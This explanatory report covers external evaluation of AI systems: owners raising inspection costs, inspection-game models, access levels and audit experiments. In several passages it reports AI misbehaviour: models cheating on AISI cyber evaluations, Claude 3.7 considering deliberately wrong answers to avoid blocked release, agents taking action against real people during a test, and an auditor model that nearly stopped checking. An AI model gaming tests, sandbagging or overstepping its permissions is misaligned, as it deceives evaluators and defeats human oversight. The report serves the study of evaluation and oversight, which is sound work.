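# Costly-to-evaluate AI: how owners make inspection expensive, how evaluators do it badly, and whether optional evaluation can work

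## What makes an AI system costly to evaluate, and who controls the cost?

An external evaluation of an AI system is an inspection by a party outside the company that built it. It may examine what the system can do, how it tends to behave, or whether the company's claims about it are true. AI companies also test their own products, but they have a stake in the results, and customers and governments have begun to want a second opinion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that leading companies' risk assessments before releasing a model now include outside tests for dangerous capabilities. Many of these inspections are voluntary, meaning that no law requires them and the company can decline.

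On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, published the results of a hacking test on three OpenAI models. Each model had to break into Zero Energy, a simulation of a company's computer network that AISI had built. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design had been through a security review and that nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result concerns what they can do, which may be more than the public could get out of them. People could still act on the result, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience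 now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### Owner, system and evaluator

In this example, OpenAI is the owner, the party that builds or controls the AI system and decides what outsiders may see. Its models are the system, and AISI is the evaluator, a role that a buyer, a hired auditor or a non-profit could also fill. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) divides outsiders into external auditors, whom the owner hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not. The difference matters a good deal for the auditor's incentives but less for access, since neither kind decides what the owner will show.

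Vojtěch Kovařík, a game theorist at the Czech Technical University in Prague, thinks the strategic contest in an evaluation is usually between the evaluator and the AI's owner, rather than between the evaluator and the AI. By the time an evaluator tests a system, the system has a fixed way of responding to each input, perhaps with some randomness. Testing reveals part of that pattern, but not the reasoning or commercial pressure that led the owner to offer this system instead of another. The owner made that choice knowing that somebody might inspect the system, and with some idea of how thoroughly. An owner who expects a cursory check is tempted to offer a system whose faults only a thorough check would find. The evaluator, in turn, decides how thoroughly to check by guessing what the owner is likely to have offered.

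*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) collects cases in which a product behaved well only under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. Some smartphones speed up when they run a common benchmark. In these cases, the products carried out a deception that people intended.

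Deception can also arise without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers bred digital organisms and tried to remove the fast replicators by checking replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. If buyers and regulators accept only AI systems that pass their tests, they will likewise select for the ability to pass, whether or not the systems behave the same way outside the tests.

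Recent models complicate this because some can recognise a test. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning from Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, which considered giving wrong answers on a biology test because high marks would supposedly block its release, but then answered correctly. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Kovařík thinks the distinction survives even here, because a company, a training process or an earlier, unobserved stretch of the AI's own planning made the choice before the evaluator arrived, and the evaluator can test only the result.

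### The parts of inspection cost

Inspection cost is everything an evaluator must spend to learn what a system will do, not only money. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) puts the computing cost of the fastest successful run on Zero Energy at about $50, but experts had spent five months building the network.

The owner has most say over access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) took the standard terms for access from software testing.

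| Level | What the evaluator can see and do | What the owner exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and read the outputs | Little beyond the system's behaviour |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Clues to the design, such as the model's size, which a skilled outsider can work out from those probabilities |
| White-box | See and work with all the internals: the weights (the numbers learned in training), the signals that pass through the network, and the effect of small changes on the output; retrain the model | Potentially the model itself |

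Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. Researchers differ on where one level of access ends and the next begins. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples the evaluator chooses, at the white-box end, while Charnock and colleagues count simple fine-tuning as grey-box. A report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore doesn't show whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model, which is one of the more revealing methods because it can bring out abilities that safety training had covered up.

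Access also affects how much work the rest of an evaluation takes. A black-box evaluator has to query a model many times to estimate how often it gives a particular rare answer, while an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can calculate the figure.

The owner also controls access to information about how it made and deployed the system, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. If a model declines to answer a dangerous question, it may not know the answer, or it may be following a hidden instruction from the owner. An evaluator who can read the instructions has a far better chance of telling which. Cen and Alur give the example of one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, it gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. The company detected the problem in 2019, and the public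 learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had the formula could have asked about the weighting at the start. Owners also learn about their systems from their own testing, and Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Strategic Evaluation* that developers often hold private benchmarks that evaluators never see.

The evaluator largely controls how skilled its staff are. It chooses whom to hire and what they work on, though it does not control its budget or the supply of experts. The owner also needs skilled people to set up secure access and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may not have them to spare.

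Control over computing is more divided. An earlier AISI test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. For the strongest models, AISI averaged ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). AISI has also found that raising the cap on computing changes how capable a model appears, so a test that stops early can understate the danger. The evaluator decides how much computing to buy, but nobody controls how much a given model needs to show the most it can do. Evaluators can reduce how much they buy by using a tool AISI has released, which stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

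The owner decides how much time evaluators get before release. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should get at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. They think that evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones. A longer evaluation can delay the launch, and if work on the model continues in the meantime, the version tested may differ from the one released.

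The remaining part is the risk of a leak, which each side only partly controls. Notes on how to get round a safeguard are useful to an attacker who steals them. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Contracts and secure rooms reduce these risks but cost money.

The evaluator also has to contain what it is testing. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several teams then tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. Most evaluation work could not resume until around the start of October.

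### Natural and deliberate cost

Some of this cost would remain however helpful the owner was. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. As Casper and colleagues point out, testers therefore have to guess which ones matter, and black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding the failures that ordinary test sets miss. Tests also become less effective over time. *Understanding the Limitations of AI Evaluation*, a research group's overview of its programme, describes a "cost ratchet" in which accounts of today's tests end up in the training data of later models, which become better at recognising and gaming them. Evaluators contribute to this whenever they publish their methods, though other scientists could hardly check their work if they didn't.

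Some of the cost of evaluating an AI system is natural, meaning that it doesn't come from the owner's choices. Some is deliberate, added by the owner to make inspection harder, for instance by withholding documents it could easily hand over. Probably the largest part in practice falls between the two, where the owner's choices make inspection more costly but were made for another reason, such as meeting a launch date or protecting trade secrets. The law often supports protecting trade secrets. For example, Cen and Alur note that California's privacy act does not require businesses to divulge them in their risk assessments.

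An outsider often cannot tell why a system is costly to evaluate. An owner may refuse white-box access because it fears theft or because it fears what the evaluator would find, and the refusal looks the same in both cases. The evidence that would distinguish them, such as internal test results, is also withheld by the owner.

An owner's argument for limiting access can be self-serving and still be right. In 2021 Google, lobbying over a draft of the EU's AI Act, argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated and cite it as a case of industry lobbying to limit auditors' access. Yet Cen and Alur, two academic computer scientists, take a similar position. They reason that the same training recipe can produce many different models, so evidence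 about the recipe is only suggestive, whereas black-box results are evidence about the system people will use. But they treat black-box access as a minimum and accept that it will sometimes fall short, so they concede much more than Google did.

An evaluator can reduce doubt about why an owner refuses access by offering to work on the owner's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights from leaving. If the owner still refuses, fear of theft is a weaker explanation, though it may still be part of the reason, as may a shortage of staff to supervise the visit.

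Owners can raise the cost of evaluation, but they can also lower it by documenting their systems clearly or opening them to inspection. *Understanding the Limitations of AI Evaluation* raises the possibility that an AI system could do some of this itself by keeping its reasoning transparent, but whether anyone can make such an arrangement robust is an open question.

### When the evaluator is the weak point

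Even if the owner gives full access, the evaluator still decides how many runs to pay for, whether to build a new test or reuse an old one, and when to stop looking. A thin evaluation costs less than a thorough one, and their reports can look much alike. A nominal evaluation is one done with too little effort or skill to find what it should.

An owner can make inspection more expensive, and an evaluator who is required to inspect can do it badly. Compulsion does not easily solve either problem, because outsiders have difficulty observing candour and effort. (Kovařík suspects that both behaviours may even do some good, since they tend to prevent evaluations that would harm one of the parties.) The simplest formal model, the simulation game, leaves out both problems by assuming that one player pays a fixed cost and learns exactly what the other player's AI will do. With real AI systems the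 cost varies, and the people who can change it have reasons to do so. Can outside evaluation still produce knowledge that others can rely on when the owner may refuse it or raise its cost, and the evaluator may skip it or do it carelessly? If it can't do so alone, what else is needed?

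## What happens when inspection costs money and nobody has to do it?

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, start from a saver called Alice, who has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI does its job, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the two sides split equally. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Alice is the evaluator and Bobble is the owner. The owner cooperates by supplying an AI that does the job, and defects by supplying one that steals. These are the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the evaluator's first:

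| | Owner cooperates | Owner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Evaluator walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If inspection is impossible, an owner that has the evaluator's trust earns 150 by defecting and only 25 by cooperating. The evaluator therefore expects the owner to defect and refuses the deal. Both get nothing, although an honest deal would have given each of them 25.

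The simulation game adds the option to inspect the AI. The owner shares some of the AI's source code, and the evaluator can pay a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and find out what it will do. This costs *c*, which is 7 in the paper's main example. The inspection is always right, and the AI cannot react to it. If the evaluator inspects, she trusts the AI if it will cooperate and walks out otherwise.

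### Why the evaluator sometimes skips the inspection

Ideally, the evaluator would always inspect and the owner would therefore always cooperate, but this is not stable. An evaluator who is sure that the owner will cooperate can save 7 by not inspecting, and an owner that suspects this can defect, betting that she won't inspect. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the only equilibrium with any inspection, both sides act partly at random.

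Suppose the owner defects with probability *d*. On average, the evaluator earns:

- 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* by trusting blindly, which is 25 − 125*d*;
- 25(1 − *d*) − *c* by inspecting, which is 25 − 25*d* − *c*.

She is willing to mix the two only if they earn the same, which happens when *d* = *c*/100. An inspection saves her 100 if the owner has defected and nothing if it hasn't, so a fee of 7 is worth paying only if the owner defects at least 7% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a player inspects sometimes but not always, the information must be worth exactly what it costs.

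The owner's payoffs determine the inspection rate. Cooperating earns the owner 25 whether or not the evaluator inspects. Defecting earns the owner 150 if the evaluator trusts blindly and nothing if she inspects. If she inspects with probability *s*, the owner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when 150(1 − *s*) = 25, so *s* = 5/6.

At a cost of 7, the owner defects 7% of the time and the evaluator inspects five times in six. On average, she earns 16.25 and the owner earns 25, whereas both would earn nothing without inspection. About 1.2% of deals end in theft because the owner defects and the evaluator doesn't inspect. At a cost of *c*, the evaluator earns 25 − 1.25*c* on average. This is no more than she would earn by inspecting every time, when she would pay the fee *c* and lose another 0.25*c* on average from deals that fall through because she finds that the owner has defected.

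In this game, the owner defects less often when inspection is cheaper, but the evaluator inspects five times in six whatever the cost.

The deal can still fail, because the game has another equilibrium in which the evaluator expects the owner to defect most of the time and so walks out without inspecting. If inspection costs 7, this equilibrium requires the owner to defect at least 72% of the time, so that an inspection would find an honest AI too rarely to be worth its cost. The owner earns nothing, but cooperating wouldn't help because the evaluator never inspects. The model doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the players will reach.

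A high enough inspection cost also rules out the better equilibrium. The evaluator's payoff, 25 − 1.25*c*, falls to zero at a cost of 20. Above that, the owner would have to defect more than 20% of the time to make inspection preferable to blind trust, and against such an owner the evaluator loses money whether she inspects or trusts blindly. She therefore stops inspecting, and the game becomes the same as the one without inspection.

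| Inspection cost | Owner defects | Evaluator inspects | Evaluator earns | Owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 19 | 19% | 5 times in 6 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | 20% or more | Never | 0 | 0 |

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player under inspection, a cheap enough inspection creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides. Whether real inspections are cheap enough depends partly on the owner.

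### What cost would the owner choose?

Both simulation-game papers treat the inspection cost as given. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) concede that in practice the owner might have some influence over the cost, and might pay part of it to win the evaluator's trust. Kovařík has since called the assumption of a given cost clearly false.

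The 2023 paper begins this argument by noting that an owner who could choose the inspection cost would generally be indifferent among all costs in a certain range. The last column of the table shows this for the trust game, where the owner earns 25 at any cost below 20. The rest of the argument is a worked extension that appears in neither paper.

Suppose the owner sets the cost of inspection before the evaluator decides anything, and she can see it. The deal itself gives the owner no reason to prefer a cost of 1 to a cost of 19. But suppose the owner also gets a small private benefit from being hard to inspect, such as protection from rivals who would copy the design or money saved by not writing documentation. If this benefit is worth 0.1 for every 1 added to the cost *c*, the owner earns 25 + 0.1*c* and will raise the cost until it is just short of 20. Raising it from 1 to 19 earns the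 owner an extra 1.8 and leaves the evaluator 22.5 worse off.

The owner doesn't need a bad motive to do this. It has no stake in the evaluator's loss, and it doesn't profit from the extra defections, because the evaluator inspects just often enough to hold the average earnings from defecting at 25. An owner with a small private reason to be open, such as wanting outside engineers to find its bugs, would therefore push the inspection cost down towards zero. The deal itself gives an owner whose system costs 30 to inspect a strong reason to get the cost below 20, but no reason to reduce it further.

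A real owner would probably keep the cost below the limit, because it cannot know exactly when the evaluator will give up, and going over the limit loses it the whole 25. The limit is also lower when the evaluator has a better alternative. If she could earn 10 elsewhere, she would quit once the cost passed 13.2. But an owner that raised the cost to 13.2 would still leave her with only 10, the same amount she could earn elsewhere.

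Research on shopping gives reason to doubt that competition between owners will solve this. In *Strategic Price Complexity in Retail Financial Markets* (2009), the economist Bruce Carlin models sellers who choose how complicated to make their prices. The more complicated the prices, the fewer customers work out who is cheapest. As more sellers enter the market, each has less chance of winning the well-informed customers, and Carlin finds that they tend to add complexity. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (2009), Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison study small online shops that sold computer memory through a price-comparison site, where customers would switch shops over tiny price differences. The shops made comparison harder, for instance by attracting customers with a cheap, low-quality product and steering them towards a better and more profitable one. An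 AI system is much harder to compare than a memory module, so AI owners have at least as much room to obstruct comparison.

The extension also assumes that the terms of the deal stay fixed. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) studies what happens when the better-informed side sets the price. An expert, such as a car mechanic, posts prices for a minor and a major repair, diagnoses the car and recommends one of the repairs. Before accepting, the customer can pay to check the recommendation as thoroughly as she likes. Kim assumes that a major repair costs the mechanic more than a repair is worth to the customer on average, so she won't accept a major repair without checking if the price earns the mechanic a profit.

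Kim's customer gains nothing if checking is either free or prohibitively expensive. If it is free, the mechanic knows that she will check whatever the repair price, and so takes all the benefit. At costs in between, the mechanic has to cut the price of the major repair to make checking worthwhile for her, and the discount is her gain. So an evaluator should not expect to gain from free inspection when the owner has the power to set prices. Kim's result doesn't justify owners making inspection as expensive as possible, since the customer gains nothing when the cost is prohibitive. As in the trust game, some cheating has to persist, because otherwise nobody would pay to check.

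### What commitment adds

The honest arrangement fails because the evaluator is tempted to save the fee. She could avoid this with a commitment, which binds her in advance in a way the owner believes. For example, she might pay the programmer before the owner chooses which AI to supply, and show the owner the receipt. The owner then knows that defecting would earn it nothing, so it always cooperates, and the evaluator earns 25 − *c*. At a cost of 7, she earns 18 instead of 16.25, and nobody steals. The deal also works at costs up to 25 instead of 20.

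The inspector can do slightly better by committing to inspect at random, as long as the owner can verify that the draw is fair. Inspecting with a probability just above 5/6 makes cooperation the better choice for the owner and earns her about 19.2. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call it leadership when an inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. She inspects about as often as she did without the commitment, but now she does so even when she expects to find nothing.

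This is also a fairly easy promise to keep. The evaluator would save only 7 by breaking it, while an owner who promised to cooperate without any inspection would gain 125 by breaking that promise. A contract or reputation that is much too weak to keep the owner honest may therefore be strong enough to make the evaluator inspect. But it would have to ensure that the inspection is done properly, and a receipt doesn't show how carefully the programmer worked.

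A commitment to inspect also doesn't stop the owner from raising the cost. If the evaluator has committed to inspecting every time, the owner earns 25 at any inspection cost up to 25, and a small private benefit from secrecy will lead the owner to raise the cost towards this new limit. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to commit to refusing any system that costs more than a certain amount to inspect. If she set the limit at 5, the owner would keep the cost at 5 or less, and she would earn at least 20. She would then be tempted to make exceptions, since turning away a system that costs 6 to inspect means giving up a deal worth 19. A large buyer that deals with many owners has more reason to keep to its limit than a saver who deals with one.

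### Why heavier penalties can fail

Economists and arms-control theorists were studying similar problems long before AI. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party follows legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and to detect any that occur as reliably and early as possible. The 2002 chapter by Avenhaus and colleagues covers parties that manipulate data to hide violations and inspectors who lack the resources to check everything.

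A well-known result in this field is that fining the owner for defecting can reduce inspection without reducing defection. Suppose the state fines the owner an amount *F* whenever the evaluator catches it defecting. Defecting now earns the owner 150(1 − *s*) − *Fs*, so it is indifferent when *s* = 125/(150 + *F*). With a fine of 350, the evaluator inspects only a quarter of the time. The owner's defection rate is still *d* = *c*/100, because that formula came from the evaluator's payoffs, which the fine doesn't change. The evaluator now inspects fewer of the defections, so more of them succeed, and at an inspection cost of 7 the share of deals that end in theft rises from about 1.2% to about 5%.

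Paying the evaluator works better. If she receives 100 each time she catches the owner defecting, the owner's defection rate halves, to 3.5%. The fine also becomes useful once she can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If the fine is 350 and she commits to inspecting slightly more than a quarter of the time, she deters all defection and earns about 23.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, the solver's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs, and a heavier penalty for the solver just lowers the rate of auditing. They also cite laboratory experiments with people, in which heavier punishment did reduce inspection but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts.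 So penalties probably have some direct effect, though less than lawmakers would hope.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained a solver and an auditor, using two copies of a small coding model. The solver wrote programs, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or abstained. Under one fixed set of rewards, the solver improved and the auditor nearly stopped writing tests. In a check partway through training, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time, and faulty programs went undetected. Adjusting the rewards during training worked better. The share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, partly because it declined more tasks. Under fixed rewards, the share was about 60%. Each figure comes from a single training run, on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about human auditors. Still, the auditor stopped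 writing tests for the reason the theory gives, that checking earns little reward when there is little to find.

Penalties can also backfire if offenders can hide. Economists had argued that the cheapest way to deter an offence is to combine a very large fine with a small chance of being caught. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), Arun Malik considers offenders who can spend money to reduce that chance. A larger fine makes them willing to spend more on avoiding it, and this spending is socially wasteful, so the largest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. The owner of an AI system could avoid detection through secrecy or a needlessly complicated design, so a heavy fine might make inspection more expensive.

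### When the AI can act at random

In the 2023 paper, an inspection reveals exactly what the AI will do. But a real AI system may use randomness that no inspector can predict, so in the 2024 follow-up an inspection reveals only the probability of each action. The follow-up also changes the payoffs slightly. An honest deal earns each side 20, a defection moves 100 from the evaluator to the owner, and an inspection costs 2.

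With this one change, inspection stops helping. An owner that was going to supply an AI that always cooperates could instead supply one that cooperates 99% of the time. An evaluator who discovered this would still trust the AI, because she would still come out well ahead on average. The owner can go lower still, because trusting an AI that cooperates with probability *p* earns the evaluator 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero as long as *p* is more than 100/120, or about 83.3%.

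By the time the evaluator decides whether to trust the AI, she has already spent 2 on the inspection, so that cost doesn't affect her decision. The owner can therefore go below 85%, the level at which she would recover the 2, down to 83.3%. There it earns about 33 from each deal instead of 20. Trusting such an AI earns the evaluator nothing on average, so inspecting would lose her 2. She doesn't inspect, and the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which she walks out.

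Kovařík and colleagues show that inspection can help again if the evaluator has a middle option, partial trust. In their example, this means secretly registering her business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. Under partial trust, the evaluator and the owner each earn 10 if the AI cooperates, and the evaluator loses 25 to the owner if it defects. The AI cannot tell partial trust from full trust. If the AI cooperates with probability *p*, full trust earns the evaluator 120*p* − 100 and partial trust earns her 35*p* − 25, so full trust is better only if *p* is above 75/85, or about 88.2%.

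The owner goes no lower than 88.2%, because below that an evaluator who inspects gives only partial trust, and the owner's average earnings from the deal fall from about 29 to about 12. At 88.2%, full trust is worth 5.9 to the evaluator, well above the fee. In the resulting equilibrium, the owner usually supplies the 88.2% AI but sometimes supplies one that always defects, and the evaluator either inspects or gives partial trust without inspecting. With a fee of 2, the owner supplies the always-defecting AI 8% of the time, and the evaluator inspects about 31% of the time. On average, the evaluator earns about 3.4 and the owner about 17.2.

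Her margin is thin and disappears once an inspection costs about 4.8. Her inspection rate again doesn't depend on the cost, so the owner earns 17.2 at any cost below that limit and, as in the simpler game, loses nothing by letting the cost rise toward it.

The result holds only if full trust is valuable enough to the owner and the AI does not find out how far the evaluator trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the AI can see the evaluator's choice before it acts, learning the AI's probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both sides. A company that tries out a new AI system with limited permissions is using a form of partial trust, but the second condition fails if the system can tell that its permissions are limited.

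Commitment would help here too. Suppose the evaluator commits in advance to inspect, and to reject any AI that cooperates less than 99% of the time. The owner then supplies an AI that just meets this pass mark, and the evaluator earns 16.8 after the fee. This works only if the owner believes the evaluator would reject an AI that cooperates 95% of the time, even though she would profit from accepting it.

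### When both sides prefer costly inspection

Cheap inspection can also destroy a deal. In another example from the 2023 paper, two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. One partner then puts the profit in an account behind a four-letter password, which the other can try to guess. A correct guess raises the guesser's payoff to 200 and leaves the first partner with −10. A wrong guess sends the guesser to jail, for a payoff of −999. Guessing is hopeless with 456,976 possible passwords, so the partnership works.

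If the would-be guesser can simulate the other partner's choice of password for less than 100, the guesser profits by learning the password and taking the money. The other partner expects this and refuses to start the business. Both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

The owner of an AI system may refuse a deal that both sides want because it fears that inspection would expose the system's weights to theft, even if it has nothing to hide about how the system behaves. In some cases, keeping the weights secret can therefore help the two sides cooperate.

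The amount an inspection reveals matters as well as its price. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can learn only probabilities learns nothing useful about a randomly chosen password, so the partnership survives. This weaker form of inspection failed in the basic trust game, but they prove that in some games it helps both sides and the stronger form doesn't. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI is safe to use may do better with an inspection that answers that question and reveals little else.

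There seems to be no simple rule for when inspection helps. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, cheap inspection can only help the inspector. In at least one of the 2023 examples, the two sides can profit only if inspection is neither free nor prohibitively expensive. Kovařík and colleagues advise working out the likely effect in a given setting before introducing inspection or changing its cost.

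### What the models leave out

Both papers assume that inspection is always accurate. Kovařík and colleagues list several ways this assumption could fail: the owner might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it, or the AI might be able to tell a simulation from reality. In the trust game, if inspection misses more than one defection in six, defecting earns the owner more than 25 even when the evaluator always inspects. The owner then always defects, and the deal collapses however little inspection costs.

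An inspection in these papers is also all or nothing. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) instead lets the auditor choose how intensively to inspect, in a game about whether an AI company has removed people's data from a model. A more intensive inspection costs more but is more likely to detect a violation. However, the paper assumes that the auditor already knows the relevant characteristics of the model and how much data the company had to remove, because public registries and legal powers supply this information.

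The simulation games also assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. The evaluator's inspection rate of 5/6 is right only if the owner earns 150 by defecting. If it earns 180, it makes 30 on average by defecting against her, more than the 25 from cooperating, so it will always defect. At an inspection cost of 7, she will then lose 22.5 per deal on average. The model also gives every owner the same incentives, so the evaluator cannot learn anything about an owner's intentions from how costly its system is to inspect. She might be able to with real owners, because they differ.

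Finally, the game has only one evaluator. A widely used AI system has many customers, and a single published inspection could serve all of them. The inspection might then be well worth its cost even if no customer would pay for it alone, but each customer would rather somebody else paid. Agarwal and colleagues expect the same free-riding when several AI auditors watch one solver. The payoffs also leave out anyone outside the deal, so an AI that cooperates with the person who inspected it could still harm other people.

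## How does secrecy raise the cost of evaluating an AI system?

In the trust game, the cost of inspection was a single number, and even a small private reason for secrecy led the owner to raise it. A real owner sets the cost through many decisions about what to withhold. Some of these make an evaluation slower or more expensive, and a few make certain findings impossible however much the evaluator spends.

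| What the owner withholds | Effect on the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Model internals | Has to infer from outputs what it could have read directly |
| Training data | Cannot check whether the model has already seen the test questions, or trace a behaviour to its source |
| Reasoning text (the working that many models write out before they answer) | Has more trouble telling a refusal from an inability |
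| Internal test results | Repeats work the owner has done, and cannot tell whether the owner published only its best runs |
| Time before release | Cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones |
| Query allowance | Gets too few runs for reliable figures |
| Permission to publish | Cannot pass on what it learned |
| Permission to test | Risks losing its account, or a lawsuit, by testing at all |

Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that external evaluators can often only query a model and read its answers. They propose describing access in three levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information about the model, might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a model much more capable than its predecessor. White-box access with comprehensive information would suit the largest jumps in capability, or cases where the decision to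 release depends on the evaluation's result. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and Charnock and colleagues believe that each of their levels matches one of the standards the Code accepts. If they are right, an owner can comply, for at least some models, while showing evaluators little besides outputs.

AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluators get no access before release and have to test the public version. Its safety filters can hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of queries can leave the results too uncertain to use.

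The version of the model that evaluators get also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models, which an evaluator cannot learn from the finished model alone.

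Some owners refuse to let evaluators test their systems. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues studied AI tools for legal research in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study. Thomson Reuters turned down their requests to test the AI research tool in Westlaw, its main legal database, so they tested another of the company's products. After the first version of the study appeared, the company objected that they had tested the wrong product and gave them access to the Westlaw tool. That tool gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support its answers, about a third of the time, compared with about a sixth of the time for the other product.

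An owner can also use its contract terms to forbid testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service, which were meant to deter misuse, also discouraged good-faith safety research. Researchers who broke the terms risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. An evaluator then has to add the risk of a lawsuit to the inspection cost, even if the testing itself is cheap.

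### How much does it help to see inside the model?

Evaluators usually ask for more access and owners usually resist, but until recently neither side had much evidence of how much a given level of access helped an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this. They simulated an evaluator with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out an audit. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how much data it had, and how large it was, using size as a stand-in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on each of three audit tasks.

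One task was to detect manipulated answers in audits of 1,500 small classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. The evaluator asks about one case, and a dishonest owner reports the model's answer to a different case, perhaps to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar case on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer.

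They scored the probe by its AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the probe always ranks the two correctly.

With access to only the model's predictions, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how much data it had. A yes or no answer doesn't show which case produced it, so the probe would have had to learn the whole model to detect a problem. Adding the model's raw score for each case, which shows how confident the model is, raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average. The model computes its answer in a series of steps called hidden layers. Adding the layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by another 0.06, then the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The average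 was still only about 0.7, so even an evaluator with all of this access would make many mistakes.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, some of the models had instructions to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe saw the conversation but not the instructions, and had to decide whether the reply was a lie. These are the average scores:

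| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for one missing layer. But once the probe had access to the layer nearest the output, each further layer added 0.01 or less. Results also varied widely between models. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. For Mistral, contrary to the average, more data could make up for the missing layers.

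The remaining task was to estimate a fairness gap, which is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Estimates were scored by their average error. Using more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the evaluator can already see.

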